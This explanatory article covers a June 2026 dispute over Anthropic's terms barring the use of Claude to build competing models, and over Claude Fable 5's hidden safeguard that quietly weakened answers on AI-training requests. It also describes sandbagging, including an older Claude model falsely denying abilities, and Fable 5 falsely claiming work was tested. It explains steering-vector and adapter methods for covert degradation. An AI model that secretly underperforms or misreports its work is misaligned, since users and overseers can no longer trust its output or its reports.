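# Andreas Kirsch, Anthropic's terms of service and the June 2026 dispute over using Claude to build open models

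## What did Andreas Kirsch say, and what was he replying to?

In June 2026 AI researchers objected that Anthropic, an American AI company, was keeping them from using its newest model, Claude Fable 5, to build models of their own. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The objections concerned two restrictions that people often confused. Anthropic's terms of service, the contract every user accepts, include a competing-use clause, which forbids using Claude to develop competing products, including AI models. Separately, Claude Fable 5 had a built-in limit that weakened its help with some kinds of AI development without notifying the user.

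Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a one-sentence reply on X that the clause was older than the model. The news aggregator Digg then misattributed to Kirsch a complaint by Will Brown, a researcher at the start-up Prime Intellect.

### Closed models, open-weight models and terms of service

Claude is a closed model, which means Anthropic does not publish its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to call another) to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, and get back only the answers. Anthropic can therefore change, restrict or withdraw the model at any time, for everyone at once.

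Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. The posts of June 2026 often call these models "open source", a slightly loose use of the term because a developer can release the parameters and still keep the training data and code private. Researchers need the parameters to look inside a model or retrain it, so much academic work depends on open-weight models. The people who build these models also use closed models such as Claude, largely to help write the large amount of code that training requires. Claude is good at writing code, and the dispute is about using it for this purpose.

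Anthropic calls its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, a contract with the user, and anyone who accesses the service thereby agrees to it. The contract includes the Acceptable Use Policy, and business customers have separate commercial terms. A company that discovers a breach of terms like these can close the account or go to court, but the contract doesn't prevent a person from typing the request or the model from answering it. Many users never read the terms and may break one of them for years without finding out.

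A system card is the record of tests and safety disclosures that a developer publishes with a model. Unlike a contract, it binds nobody. The one for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and its subjects range from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. Kirsch cited the card in his reply, although his point was about the contract.

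### The release of 9 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are one model with the same parameters but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic described the underlying model as the most capable it had trained, so by any ordinary standard it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

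The company had been much more cautious in April, when it gave a predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly this changed, with the company releasing a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

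Anthropic said that a new set of classifiers made the public version possible. These are separate AI systems that read requests and flag those in a restricted category. Anthropic's release announcement listed three categories: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said that these fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It conceded that some would be false positives, meaning permitted requests flagged by mistake, because it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner.

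Anthropic also disclosed in the system card, but not in the announcement's list, that Fable 5 would give weaker help on requests it classed as frontier LLM development, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company made this limit visible within two days, after researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage".

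When Brown complained that he was barred from using Fable 5, he was talking about Anthropic's own rules, not the government-ordered suspension that began the same week. On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models for all users because a US government order required it to keep foreign nationals from using them, and it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

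### The exchange on X

Brown wrote that Fable 5 was the first public model he was explicitly barred from using for his work. He also wrote that "capability and alignment research are coupled". Capability research aims to make AI models able to do more, and alignment research aims to make them act as intended and avoid harm. Together, these remarks suggest that a company that shuts outsiders out of capability research also hinders their work on safety, whatever it intends. Researchers disagree about how far that is true.

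Kirsch answered that "according to their Terms of Service you were already not allowed to use it", and cited the system card. He was apparently referring to the sentence "Using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service", which Anthropic had placed in the same passage that disclosed the hidden limit. Most of the anger was about the surrounding sentences, which dealt with secrecy. Willison quoted the sentence about the terms on his blog on 10 June. It also appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models.

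Kirsch's phrase "not allowed to use it" must mean "not allowed to use it for that work", since Brown remained free to use Claude for anything that did not compete with Anthropic. "It" probably means Claude in general, because Fable 5 had only just come out.

Kirsch was right on that narrow point. The consumer terms linked from the system card had been in force for eight months when Fable 5 appeared, and Anthropic itself used the word "already" in its statement about competing models. It kept that statement when it revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new, visible safeguard, and changed only the description of how it would enforce the rule. If the clause covered Brown's work in June, it also covered the same work when he used earlier Claude models, so Fable 5 cannot have been the first model to which it applied.

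Brown's complaint still has substance, largely because of the word "explicitly". A user could think that a general clause about competing products concerned somebody else, such as a rival selling a chatbot. In the system card, Anthropic gave examples of the work it had in mind: pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure, and the design of chips for machine learning. Prime Intellect is best known for distributed training, which spreads the work over many machines. So Brown could fairly say that a developer had now named his occupation and built something to hinder it, even though the written terms had never given him the permission he felt he had lost.

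Only the contract barred the work, and the contract was old. The new hidden limit let requests through but made the answers worse. By using the word "barred", Brown combines the two and makes the ban sound new, which is easy to do when a company announces both in one paragraph. Kirsch's reply separates them.

Kirsch's reply did not address Brown's other point, that capability and alignment research are coupled, or say whether he thought the clause was a good one. Digg's page also links to a second post by Kirsch. The post's X ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 10 June, the day after the release. Its text has not turned up, nor has any longer thread, essay or interview in which Kirsch gives his view of Anthropic's terms.

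### The two researchers and their interests

Kirsch comes from Romania and grew up in southern Germany. According to his former research group's profile, OATML's *Andreas Kirsch*, he studied computer science and mathematics in Munich, worked as a software engineer for Google and YouTube in Zurich and as a research engineer at DeepMind in London, and then did a doctorate at Oxford between 2018 and 2023 under Yarin Gal, who specializes in how machine-learning systems can estimate their own uncertainty. By April 2026 he was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

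Much of his published work is about choosing which data a model should learn from. The best-known paper listed in ML Anthology's *Kirsch, Andreas* is probably *BatchBALD* (2019), on active learning, in which a program picks the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. An earlier method, BALD, scored each example by how much its label was expected to reveal about the model's parameters. Taking the highest scorers together tends to select near-duplicates that add little to one another. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, so that overlapping information counts only once. A 2022 paper with Sören Mindermann and others applies a related idea to training in general, prioritising data points that are learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt.

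Methods like these help a model learn more from less data, which puts them near capability research, and his Oxford profile lists ethics and safety in AI among his interests. He was well placed to have an opinion on Brown's coupling claim, but he didn't give one in his reply.

Outside his field, Kirsch was by then known for criticising his own employer. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Kirsch posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He also criticised the contract's "meaningless weasel words", which he thought were there for public relations, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

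More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. According to Fortune (2026), 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind then backed a bid to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI, and the workers wrote to management asking it to recognise two unions.

Kirsch supported that campaign, and by the end of June he had a broader criticism of how Google DeepMind governs itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it in his newsletter, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had relied on a strong safety culture and trust in good leadership when they could have set up formal governance, and this approach failed when the Pentagon contract tested it. Union recognition would give the staff some leverage of their own. The criticism shows that Kirsch reads contracts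 closely and distrusts soft assurances, but it doesn't address Anthropic's terms.

Kirsch has an indirect professional interest in the June dispute. Google sells Gemini in competition with Claude, so a dispute that embarrasses Anthropic does his employer no harm. A lab that builds frontier models is also about the clearest example of a competitor under the clause. But Kirsch presumably has Google's own models to work with, and he did not say that Anthropic's rules had harmed him. His record that spring doesn't look like company loyalty either. On military contracts, the subject he cared about most in public, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands and Google had given in.

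Brown has a direct interest in the dispute. He works at Prime Intellect, which trains and releases open-weight models, the INTELLECT series, and provides computing power and software to others who want to train their own. His work there is on reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. He also wrote *verifiers*, an open-source library for this kind of training. A model that writes training code well is very valuable to such a small company, and losing it matters more than it would at Google, which has hundreds of specialists and its own frontier model. Brown's argument may still be sound, but he was one of the people the restriction was designed to affect, and his claim that it also harms alignment research would, if accepted, be useful to his employer.

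### Correction, irony or criticism

The simplest reading is that Kirsch was correcting Brown, because Brown had said "first" and Kirsch said "already" and gave a source. On this reading, he may not have been taking a side. He could equally have been telling Brown that the fuss was misplaced, since his permissions had not changed.

The same words can also be read as a dry joke. Someone might say "You were already not allowed" to a colleague who has been breaking a rule for a year and only finds out when complaining about a new one. Researchers on X often talk to each other this way. Nothing in the sentence shows that it is a joke, but deadpan jokes are seldom marked, and tone is hard to judge from a single line of text.

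Kirsch may also have been criticising Anthropic. If the terms had always forbidden this work, then the company had been hostile to outside model-builders for longer, and more broadly, than the argument about one hidden limit suggested, and the people angry about Fable 5 were late to object. This reading is somewhat plausible because Kirsch readily criticises AI companies in public. But his sentence contains no explicit blame, and his known complaints in 2026 were about military contracts and internal governance. Inferring his view of competing-use clauses from those complaints would be a guess.

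These readings are compatible, since someone can state a fact, enjoy its irony and disapprove of the rule in the same fourteen words. The evidence indicates that Kirsch made an accurate factual claim about Anthropic's terms. His attitude to the clause is unknown, and descriptions of him as a critic of it or a defender of Anthropic go beyond the evidence.

### The Digg headline

Digg put Kirsch in the headline of its item on the dispute and wrote in the accompanying text that Anthropic's policy treats capability and alignment research as inseparable. A reader who saw only that page would conclude that a Google DeepMind scientist had attacked Anthropic over the link between the two kinds of research, which Kirsch had not mentioned. Whoever or whatever wrote the summary probably took Brown's post and the reply beneath it for a single statement, though Digg has not explained how the text was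 produced.

The description of the policy is a separate and more misleading mistake. The view that capability and alignment research are intertwined was Brown's, and he offered it as a reason to object to what Anthropic had done. Anthropic's position depends on something close to the opposite. In the revised system card, the company wrote that its classifiers "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and should leave the great majority of AI research untouched. That only makes sense if one can separate work that speeds up frontier models from other research, including safety research, and Brown doubted that anyone could.

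Digg presented its sentence as a description of Anthropic's policy, but it is easier to defend as a comment on the policy's effects, which is again Brown's criticism. A classifier processes only the text of a request, not the purpose behind it, so it might well treat a safety researcher building a training pipeline exactly like a competitor building one.

By putting Kirsch at the centre, the headline also made the dispute look like a quarrel between two of the largest AI laboratories. The complaint actually came from a small company that had been using a larger company's product to build open-weight models.

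## What do Anthropic's terms forbid?

Anthropic has two main contracts for Claude, and a person's account determines which one applies. The consumer terms cover the individual plans, which are Free, Pro and Max. The commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can come under either contract, because people use it through both personal subscriptions and employers' API accounts. An engineer at a small company like Prime Intellect could therefore make the same request under either contract, depending on which account they used.

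Both contracts contain a competing-use clause, but the wording differs in ways that matter to anyone building an open-weight model.

### The two clauses

Anthropic's consumer terms list things that users may not do with Claude or help anyone else do. The second item bars them from using it "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services ...". The same sentence also bans reselling Claude.

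Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so.

The main difference is that the commercial clause bars businesses from training "competing" AI models, while the consumer clause, at least on its face, bars individuals from training any. This is odd, since a business is much more likely to be a real competitor. Only the commercial clause provides for approval, although Anthropic could presumably still make a separate agreement with an individual.

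Both clauses cover more than distillation because they restrict what a person uses Claude for. Someone who asks Claude to debug the training code for a rival chatbot would breach both, even if the chatbot is never trained on text Claude wrote. A rule about training data alone would hardly have affected developers who use Claude only to write code.

### Does "including" cover all model training?

On a narrow reading of the consumer clause, "including" introduces examples of competing products, so training a model breaks the rule only if the model competes with Anthropic. On a broad reading, the clause treats all model training as competition and bans it.

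The difficulty comes from the word "any". Suppose a park bans "games that disturb other visitors, including any ball games". Some people would conclude that they can't play ball games there at all, and others that they can if they play quietly. The commercial terms favour the broad reading, because Anthropic evidently knew how to write "competing AI models" when it meant only those. The phrase "including to develop or train" also favours it, because repeating the verb makes the item read more like a further forbidden use of Claude than a description of the competing products.

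But the broad reading would forbid using Claude to build a spam filter, forecast a shop's sales or do the regression exercises in a statistics course, since these all involve "machine learning algorithms". Anthropic sells Claude to banks, hospitals and laboratories that routinely do such work, and it can't plausibly want to forbid it. The clause's other example, reselling Claude, is a natural way of competing with Anthropic, which suggests that the examples illustrate competition rather than extend the ban beyond it.

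The narrow reading is probably the better one. An individual could also appeal to the common rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a contract against the party that wrote it. Business customers have given up that argument, because under the commercial terms neither side counts as the drafter. Those terms also provide that "including" is not limiting, so the examples are not a complete list, and a customer can breach the terms by building a competing product without training a model. But the open-ended list doesn't make a model count as competing if it otherwise wouldn't.

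Even on the narrow reading, the scope of the ban is unclear, because Anthropic does not define competition. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, a record from an independent service that monitors companies' terms, notes that this gap in the commercial clause creates uncertainty for neighbouring kinds of AI development. The consumer terms have the same gap, and there "our Services" means whatever Anthropic offers to individuals. Anthropic can thus widen the ban by launching a product, without changing the terms. By 2026 its products included tools for design, security and web browsing. A start-up that sells a program for finding security holes would hardly have competed with a chatbot company in 2023, but it might compete with Anthropic now.

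### Anthropic's own explanation

Anthropic explains what it means by competition most fully in a help-centre article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* It had the text online by 14 June 2026, five days after the release of Fable 5. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted it in August.

According to the article, customers may use Claude's outputs to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's. Its examples are specialised tools for tasks such as detecting whether a review is positive or negative, sorting content into categories, summarising, searching and spotting anomalies. Customers may not use the outputs to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. This fits the narrow reading and helps define "compete". A model competes if it does the same general job as Claude, apparently whatever its size or price.

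However, the article is inconsistent. Near the top, Anthropic writes that it prohibits customers from using its services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission". This is the broad reading again, since it doesn't mention competition. Anthropic also prohibits using Claude's outputs as the "training targets" for a model, the answers it learns to reproduce. Taken literally, this rules out the review classifier that Anthropic allows in the same article, since an obvious way to build one is to have Claude label reviews and train on the labels. Anthropic presumably means training targets for competing models.

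Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. The first is safety, because a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't see how people use it. The second is commercial, because customers would be using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. The commercial reason explains the rule better, since the article permits training a summarising tool on Claude's outputs, even though that tool also lacks Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor it either. But a summariser can do much less harm than a general-purpose model, so a rule based only on safety might forbid roughly the same things.

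The article also calls such restrictions standard across the AI industry, which is plausible because every company that sells access to a frontier model has the same reason to want them. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks, but that is weak support because the category seems to cover almost any restriction on use. Its examples include a Mailchimp rule about products in demand during the Covid pandemic and a Stripe rule about government and utility businesses.

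The article probably doesn't bind anyone. The consumer terms require users to follow guidelines that Anthropic posts "on the Services", and a help page might count as one. But those terms also limit the agreement to the contract itself and whatever it expressly incorporates. The commercial terms incorporate several named documents, including the Usage Policy and the price list, but not help articles. The article is more useful as evidence of how Anthropic interprets its own clause. If Anthropic accused a customer of a breach for training a review classifier, the customer could reasonably cite it.

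### How old the clause is

The bar goes back at least to 6 September 2023, when Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023) took effect for both the app and the API, though Digg's summary presented it as new. The 2023 terms forbade users to develop anything that would "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's services, followed by the same words about developing or training any AI models. The clause was therefore at least two years and nine months old when Fable 5 came out, which supports Kirsch's "already".

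The narrower wording for businesses is nearly as old. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), effective that January, gave organisations their own contract and introduced the phrase "competing AI models". In the consumer terms of February 2024, Anthropic dropped "supplant" but kept the words about model training unchanged. The ban on reselling was in neither of those texts, but Anthropic had added it to the British consumer terms by May 2025.

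Another change, which went almost unnoticed, helps independent researchers. In February 2024 the consumer terms covered individuals who used an API key. Under the October 2025 version, the commercial terms cover all API keys, so a researcher working alone can be covered by their narrower clause by paying for API access instead of a subscription.

*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which Anthropic published in August, announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether the company trained its models on their conversations. Anthropic did not present the October 2025 revision as related to competitors. An individual subscriber may therefore be helping to train Claude under a contract that forbids them to use Claude's answers to train a competing model. The commercial terms, by contrast, forbid Anthropic to train on customers' content.

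The wording of the clauses quoted above did not change after the dispute either. ConductAtlas captured the commercial clause on 11 May 2026, about a month before the release of Fable 5, and the terms on Anthropic's site on 23 November contained the same words. The consumer terms were still dated 8 October 2025, although the page by then listed Fable among Anthropic's models. Anthropic did revise its Usage Policy, a separate document about harmful uses that both contracts incorporate, with changes that took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of these changes as clarifications of existing rules and attributes the new examples to misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

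### Four cases

Suppose a student with a Pro subscription has Claude write a script to fine-tune a small open model, which means training a published model further on a narrower set of examples. The student is in breach on the broad reading, because they are training a model, but almost certainly not on the narrow one, because coursework is hardly a product and doesn't compete with anyone. If the student instead has Claude write thousands of chat replies, trains the small model to imitate them and puts the result online as a general assistant, Anthropic's article prohibits it, even though the model would be far too weak to take customers from Claude.

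The clearest breach of the four is a non-profit using Claude to help build a fully open language model, with its parameters, training data and code published. A general-purpose language model does the same job as Claude, and it competes even if it is free, because people may use it instead of paying Anthropic. Neither clause has an exception for non-profits or small models, and Anthropic's article puts general-purpose chatbots on the prohibited list without qualification. This weakens any argument that the non-profit isn't competing because it sells nothing or because its model is too small to replace Claude for anyone. If the organisation has a commercial account, it can ask Anthropic for approval.

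The terms are harder to apply to a start-up that sells training tools for open models, which is the case closest to Brown's employer. Anthropic doesn't list a model-training service among its products, so a library for training models does not obviously compete with anything it sells. The rule against supporting third parties applies only when those third parties are themselves using Claude to build a competing product. Customers who build a rival to Claude with the start-up's tools, without using Claude, are therefore not doing anything the clause forbids.

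The consumer terms pose a greater risk to the start-up. Software for reinforcement learning is arguably a "machine learning algorithm", so on the broad reading an engineer who writes it with a personal Claude subscription breaches those terms as soon as the work begins. If the company also releases its own general-purpose models, as Prime Intellect does, using Claude to build them is a breach under either contract. The system card mentions distributed training infrastructure, but this doesn't extend either clause to the tools, because the card is not part of either contract.

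Finally, a safety group trains a model in order to study it. It might train a small model to deceive its users and then test whether anyone can detect the deception. If the model stays in the laboratory, there is no product and no competition, so the narrow reading allows this. But neither clause exempts research, and a good purpose is no defence on the broad reading. The group has a weaker case if it trains the model on Claude's outputs, because a model that holds conversations is designed for open-ended text generation, which Anthropic's article prohibits. Good scientific practice suggests publishing the parameters so that others can check the results, but doing so would bring the group even closer to the non-profit's position.

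So the clause plainly bars the non-profit's model and any general-purpose model the start-up releases. The student, the safety group and the start-up's tools are arguable cases, and in each the commercial terms give more protection than the consumer terms.

### What Anthropic can do about a breach

Anthropic's simplest remedy is to cut off the account. The consumer terms let it do this without notice or a refund if it believes a user has broken the rules. Business customers have somewhat more protection. Anthropic can suspend them for a breach only if it reasonably believes there is one, and it must make reasonable efforts to notify them and to restore access once they have fixed the problem.

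Going to court is less straightforward. Individuals agree that a breach would cause Anthropic irreparable harm and that an injunction, a court order to stop, would be the best remedy. They also give up the right to oppose an injunction or demand proof of actual damage. But judges do not have to accept a contract's description of the harm, and a judge ruling on the student's case would first need to decide what "including" means. California law governs the consumer terms, and disputes go to courts in San Francisco.

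A dispute between Anthropic and a business customer goes to a single arbitrator if 45 days of talks fail. The hearing is in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Arbitration is usually private, so even a decision about what "competing" means might never help other customers. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction.

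Damages would be a weak threat against a commercial customer. The commercial terms exclude lost profits for both parties and cap what either owes at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for certain claims by third parties. A start-up that had spent $40,000 on the API in that period would owe Anthropic at most $40,000, however much business Anthropic lost to its model. The cap in the consumer terms protects only Anthropic, so an individual is more exposed than a company, at least on paper.

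Under both contracts, Anthropic also transfers its rights in Claude's outputs to users only if they comply with the terms. In principle, someone who trains a competing model could lose ownership of the text they trained it on. But Anthropic transfers only the rights it has, "if any", and it may have none, because a US federal appeals court has held that copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, Anthropic has little legal power over people who never agreed to its terms, such as a developer who collects Claude's answers from public websites.

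Competition law might also limit the clause. ConductAtlas notes that restrictions on competitive use could conflict with US antitrust law if a company used them to shut rivals out of a market, though it does not present this as a judgment on whether the clause is enforceable. Under both contracts, a delay in enforcing a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later, so a researcher who has trained models with Claude's help for two years has not gained permission to continue, even if Anthropic has tolerated it so far.

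All these remedies depend on Anthropic finding out what somebody is building, which is hard to tell from a request to fix some code. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to act on the request itself.

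## How did Claude Fable 5 weaken answers without telling the user?

Anthropic described the first version of its frontier-development safeguard in a few paragraphs of section 1.5 of the system card. It rewrote them two days later, but the original wording survives because Willison and Interconnects quoted it as soon as people noticed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted the end of the passage most fully, including Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

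### From the request to the weaker answer

The process began when Anthropic's system detected a request "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic didn't explain how the detection worked, but it may have worked like the company's cybersecurity safeguard, which Anthropic described in more detail. According to Anthropic, that safeguard screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

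Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to the visible fallback. For requests about frontier development, the system kept Fable 5 but changed how it handled the request, and the user received the weaker answer under Fable 5's name, with no notice. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

In the passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) as examples of how it would limit the model's effectiveness. It didn't specify which of these it used, whether it combined them or whether it had other methods. Developers normally use all three to improve or study models.

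Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Suppose a user asks for the fastest way to spread a training run over 512 chips of a particular type. Before passing the question on, the system could remove the details about the chips or add an instruction to use only textbook methods. The model then answers a vaguer question, perhaps quite well, but the user still sees the original on the screen.

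A steering vector changes the model's calculations without changing the question. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Engineers can record these numbers while the model writes expert answers and beginners' answers. Subtracting the beginners' average from the expert average gives a direction, *v*, that roughly corresponds to expertise. For a flagged request, the system could replace the activations *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. Asked about the 512 chips, the model might then recommend a standard method and leave out the adjustment that an expert would make.

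Steering can have side effects because a direction rarely corresponds to exactly one trait. In safety tests, when Anthropic steered Mythos 5 to be less aware of being graded, the model's communication style in coding tasks also changed.

PEFT changes the model's parameters through a small add-on, which is trained while the original parameters stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts most or all of the parameters, which takes a lot of computation. In LoRA, the most popular form of PEFT, the add-on turns a table of parameters *W* into *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company could train such an add-on with questions about training pipelines paired with mediocre answers, and load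 it only for flagged requests, so that other requests would still go to the normal model.

Anthropic didn't publish how much weaker the answers became. A weakened Fable 5 may still have given better answers than Opus 4.8, in which case the hidden safeguard lowered answer quality less than a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 would have. Mowshowitz thought the secrecy was a bad mistake, but he also thought that, judging only by the model's outputs, it was the most user-friendly option.

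### Anthropic's reason for secrecy

When Anthropic announced the reversal through its ClaudeDevs account on X, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard "can be targeted more narrowly", which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz quoted the statement in full and accepted it as the real reason.

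If users are notified when a request triggers the safeguard, someone trying to get around it can learn which requests it catches. The developer then has to make the safeguard broad enough to catch variations too, which also catches more innocent users. Without a notice, there is much less to learn from, so the safeguard can be limited more closely to the requests that worry the developer.

This trade-off is real, but it leaves out the effect on people whose requests were never affected. Mowshowitz argued that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests does more damage than a visible one affecting 0.3% if users start to worry about 3% of their requests. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the worry, but he is probably right about the direction. Seeing no notice reassures users only if the safeguard would have shown one.

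Anthropic hid each intervention but disclosed the policy, so any laboratory that read the card knew to distrust Fable 5's advice on training models. According to Mowshowitz, the company clarified that it was mainly aiming at foreign adversaries, who have little reason to fear its terms of service or the loss of an account. A well-funded adversary could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models or its own engineers, though a student or small company has fewer ways to check. The adversary would have trouble measuring how much worse the answers were, because it had never seen the full-strength versions, but it could stop relying on the model for that work.

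The argument that Anthropic lacked time to build a visible safeguard is weaker than it first appears. Within two days of the release, the company announced that a visible replacement would arrive that week and warned users to expect more false positives. It could therefore have had a visible safeguard at or very near launch if it had accepted lower precision, so the main advantage of the hidden version was that it was more precise.

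### Why cybersecurity and biology were different

Anthropic used visible fallbacks where misuse is most dangerous, though that is where it should have most wanted hidden safeguards if they are narrower, quicker to build and harder to probe. Its statement on X doesn't explain why it treated AI research requests differently. Lambert also questioned the difference in Interconnects, asking why Anthropic had no classifier that openly downgraded those requests.

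One possible explanation is that Anthropic needed to know how much help a flagged user would still get. When Opus 4.8 takes over, the help is limited to what Opus 4.8 can give, and Anthropic had already tested that model. Anthropic relied on this in the card when it concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently triggered in its cybersecurity tests. In one test of how far a model gets in attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. A weakened Fable 5 would have been less predictable, and Anthropic would have had to show separately that it was weak enough. Some leftover help mattered less for frontier development, where the aim was to avoid speeding up competitors.

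Hidden weakening could also do direct harm in cybersecurity and biology. A hospital that asks whether its software has security holes may get a clean report from a poor search and leave the holes open. A toxicologist could act on bad advice about a dose. With a visible fallback, these people at least know to check elsewhere. This is a good reason to avoid secrecy in those fields, and it partly applies to AI development, where a bad design can waste weeks of expensive computing time.

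Anthropic kept using fallback for biology even when it seriously hindered legitimate users. In a later post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company acknowledged that the model still handed dual-use requests, meaning those with both harmless and harmful applications, to an Opus model in areas such as virology and molecular design, and that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic evidently preferred a broad, visible restriction in this field to a narrow, hidden one.

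So Anthropic's reason makes sense for a category where slowing people down is enough and the company thinks mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't justify hidden safeguards in general.

### Mistakes that nobody could report

The secrecy also removed the usual way of correcting a classifier, which is for users to report its mistakes. After the reversal, Anthropic listed several ways for users to report flags they think are wrong, including a feedback command in Claude Code and an appeal form for API customers. But while the safeguard was hidden, a researcher whose permitted request had triggered it would not have known there was a mistake to report.

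Anthropic could check a sample of flagged requests to test its claim that hidden safeguards produce very few false positives, but outsiders couldn't test the claim, and the people best placed to recognise a mistake didn't know they had been flagged. The safeguard could also have grown to cover more subjects without anyone outside the company noticing, though there is no evidence that it did during the two days or so before Anthropic announced the change.

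Users also had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and Fable 5 made plenty of those. Anthropic's list of the model's shortcomings included Claude saying it had tested a piece of work end to end when it hadn't, and declaring a software release healthy without checking properly. A researcher who received work like this on a training pipeline might suspect the safeguard, the model or their own instructions, and each would call for a different response. Trying again may help if the model made a mistake, but it wastes time if the safeguard is active.

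Users may also blame a hidden safeguard for failures it did not cause. Goldman noted that developers had already complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it perform worse. After the Fable 5 disclosure, many people on X were confident, without data, that the safeguard was affecting far more than 0.03% of requests, and Anthropic could not easily prove them wrong.

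### Benchmarks

Anyone comparing models on benchmarks, or standard tests, needs to know which model produced each answer. Even visible fallbacks made this difficult. The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Claude Code showed the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

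Testers could tell when Fable 5 had refused a question and Opus 4.8 had answered it, so they could publish more than one score. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, gave Fable 5 about 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the refused ones, and about 56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had stepped in. Readers can use these results to estimate roughly how much the safeguards reduced performance.

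With hidden weakening, testers would have seen a single score that combined the model's skill with the safeguard's unknown effect. The problem is most obvious for tests of AI development. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, includes the design of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. If Fable 5 had done badly on that task, an outside tester couldn't have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had weakened its answers. Safety researchers also use such tests to judge how close AI is to speeding up its own development, so an artificially low score could mislead them.

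### Was it deception?

AI safety researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Won't vs. Can't*, a post by Anthropic's alignment researchers, defines it as intentionally downplaying or denying one's capabilities. It gives the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model that could draw pictures out of text characters but often claimed it couldn't when the subject seemed harmful. The researchers mainly worried that a model that sandbags in a test of dangerous abilities could lead its developer to think it is safer than it is.

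The hidden safeguard also went against Anthropic's own instructions to Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that if Claude helps with a task, it should do its best or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude may keep its reasons private, but the user should know that it isn't fully helping. Claude should refuse to hide this even for businesses that build products on it. Whatever their instructions, it should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

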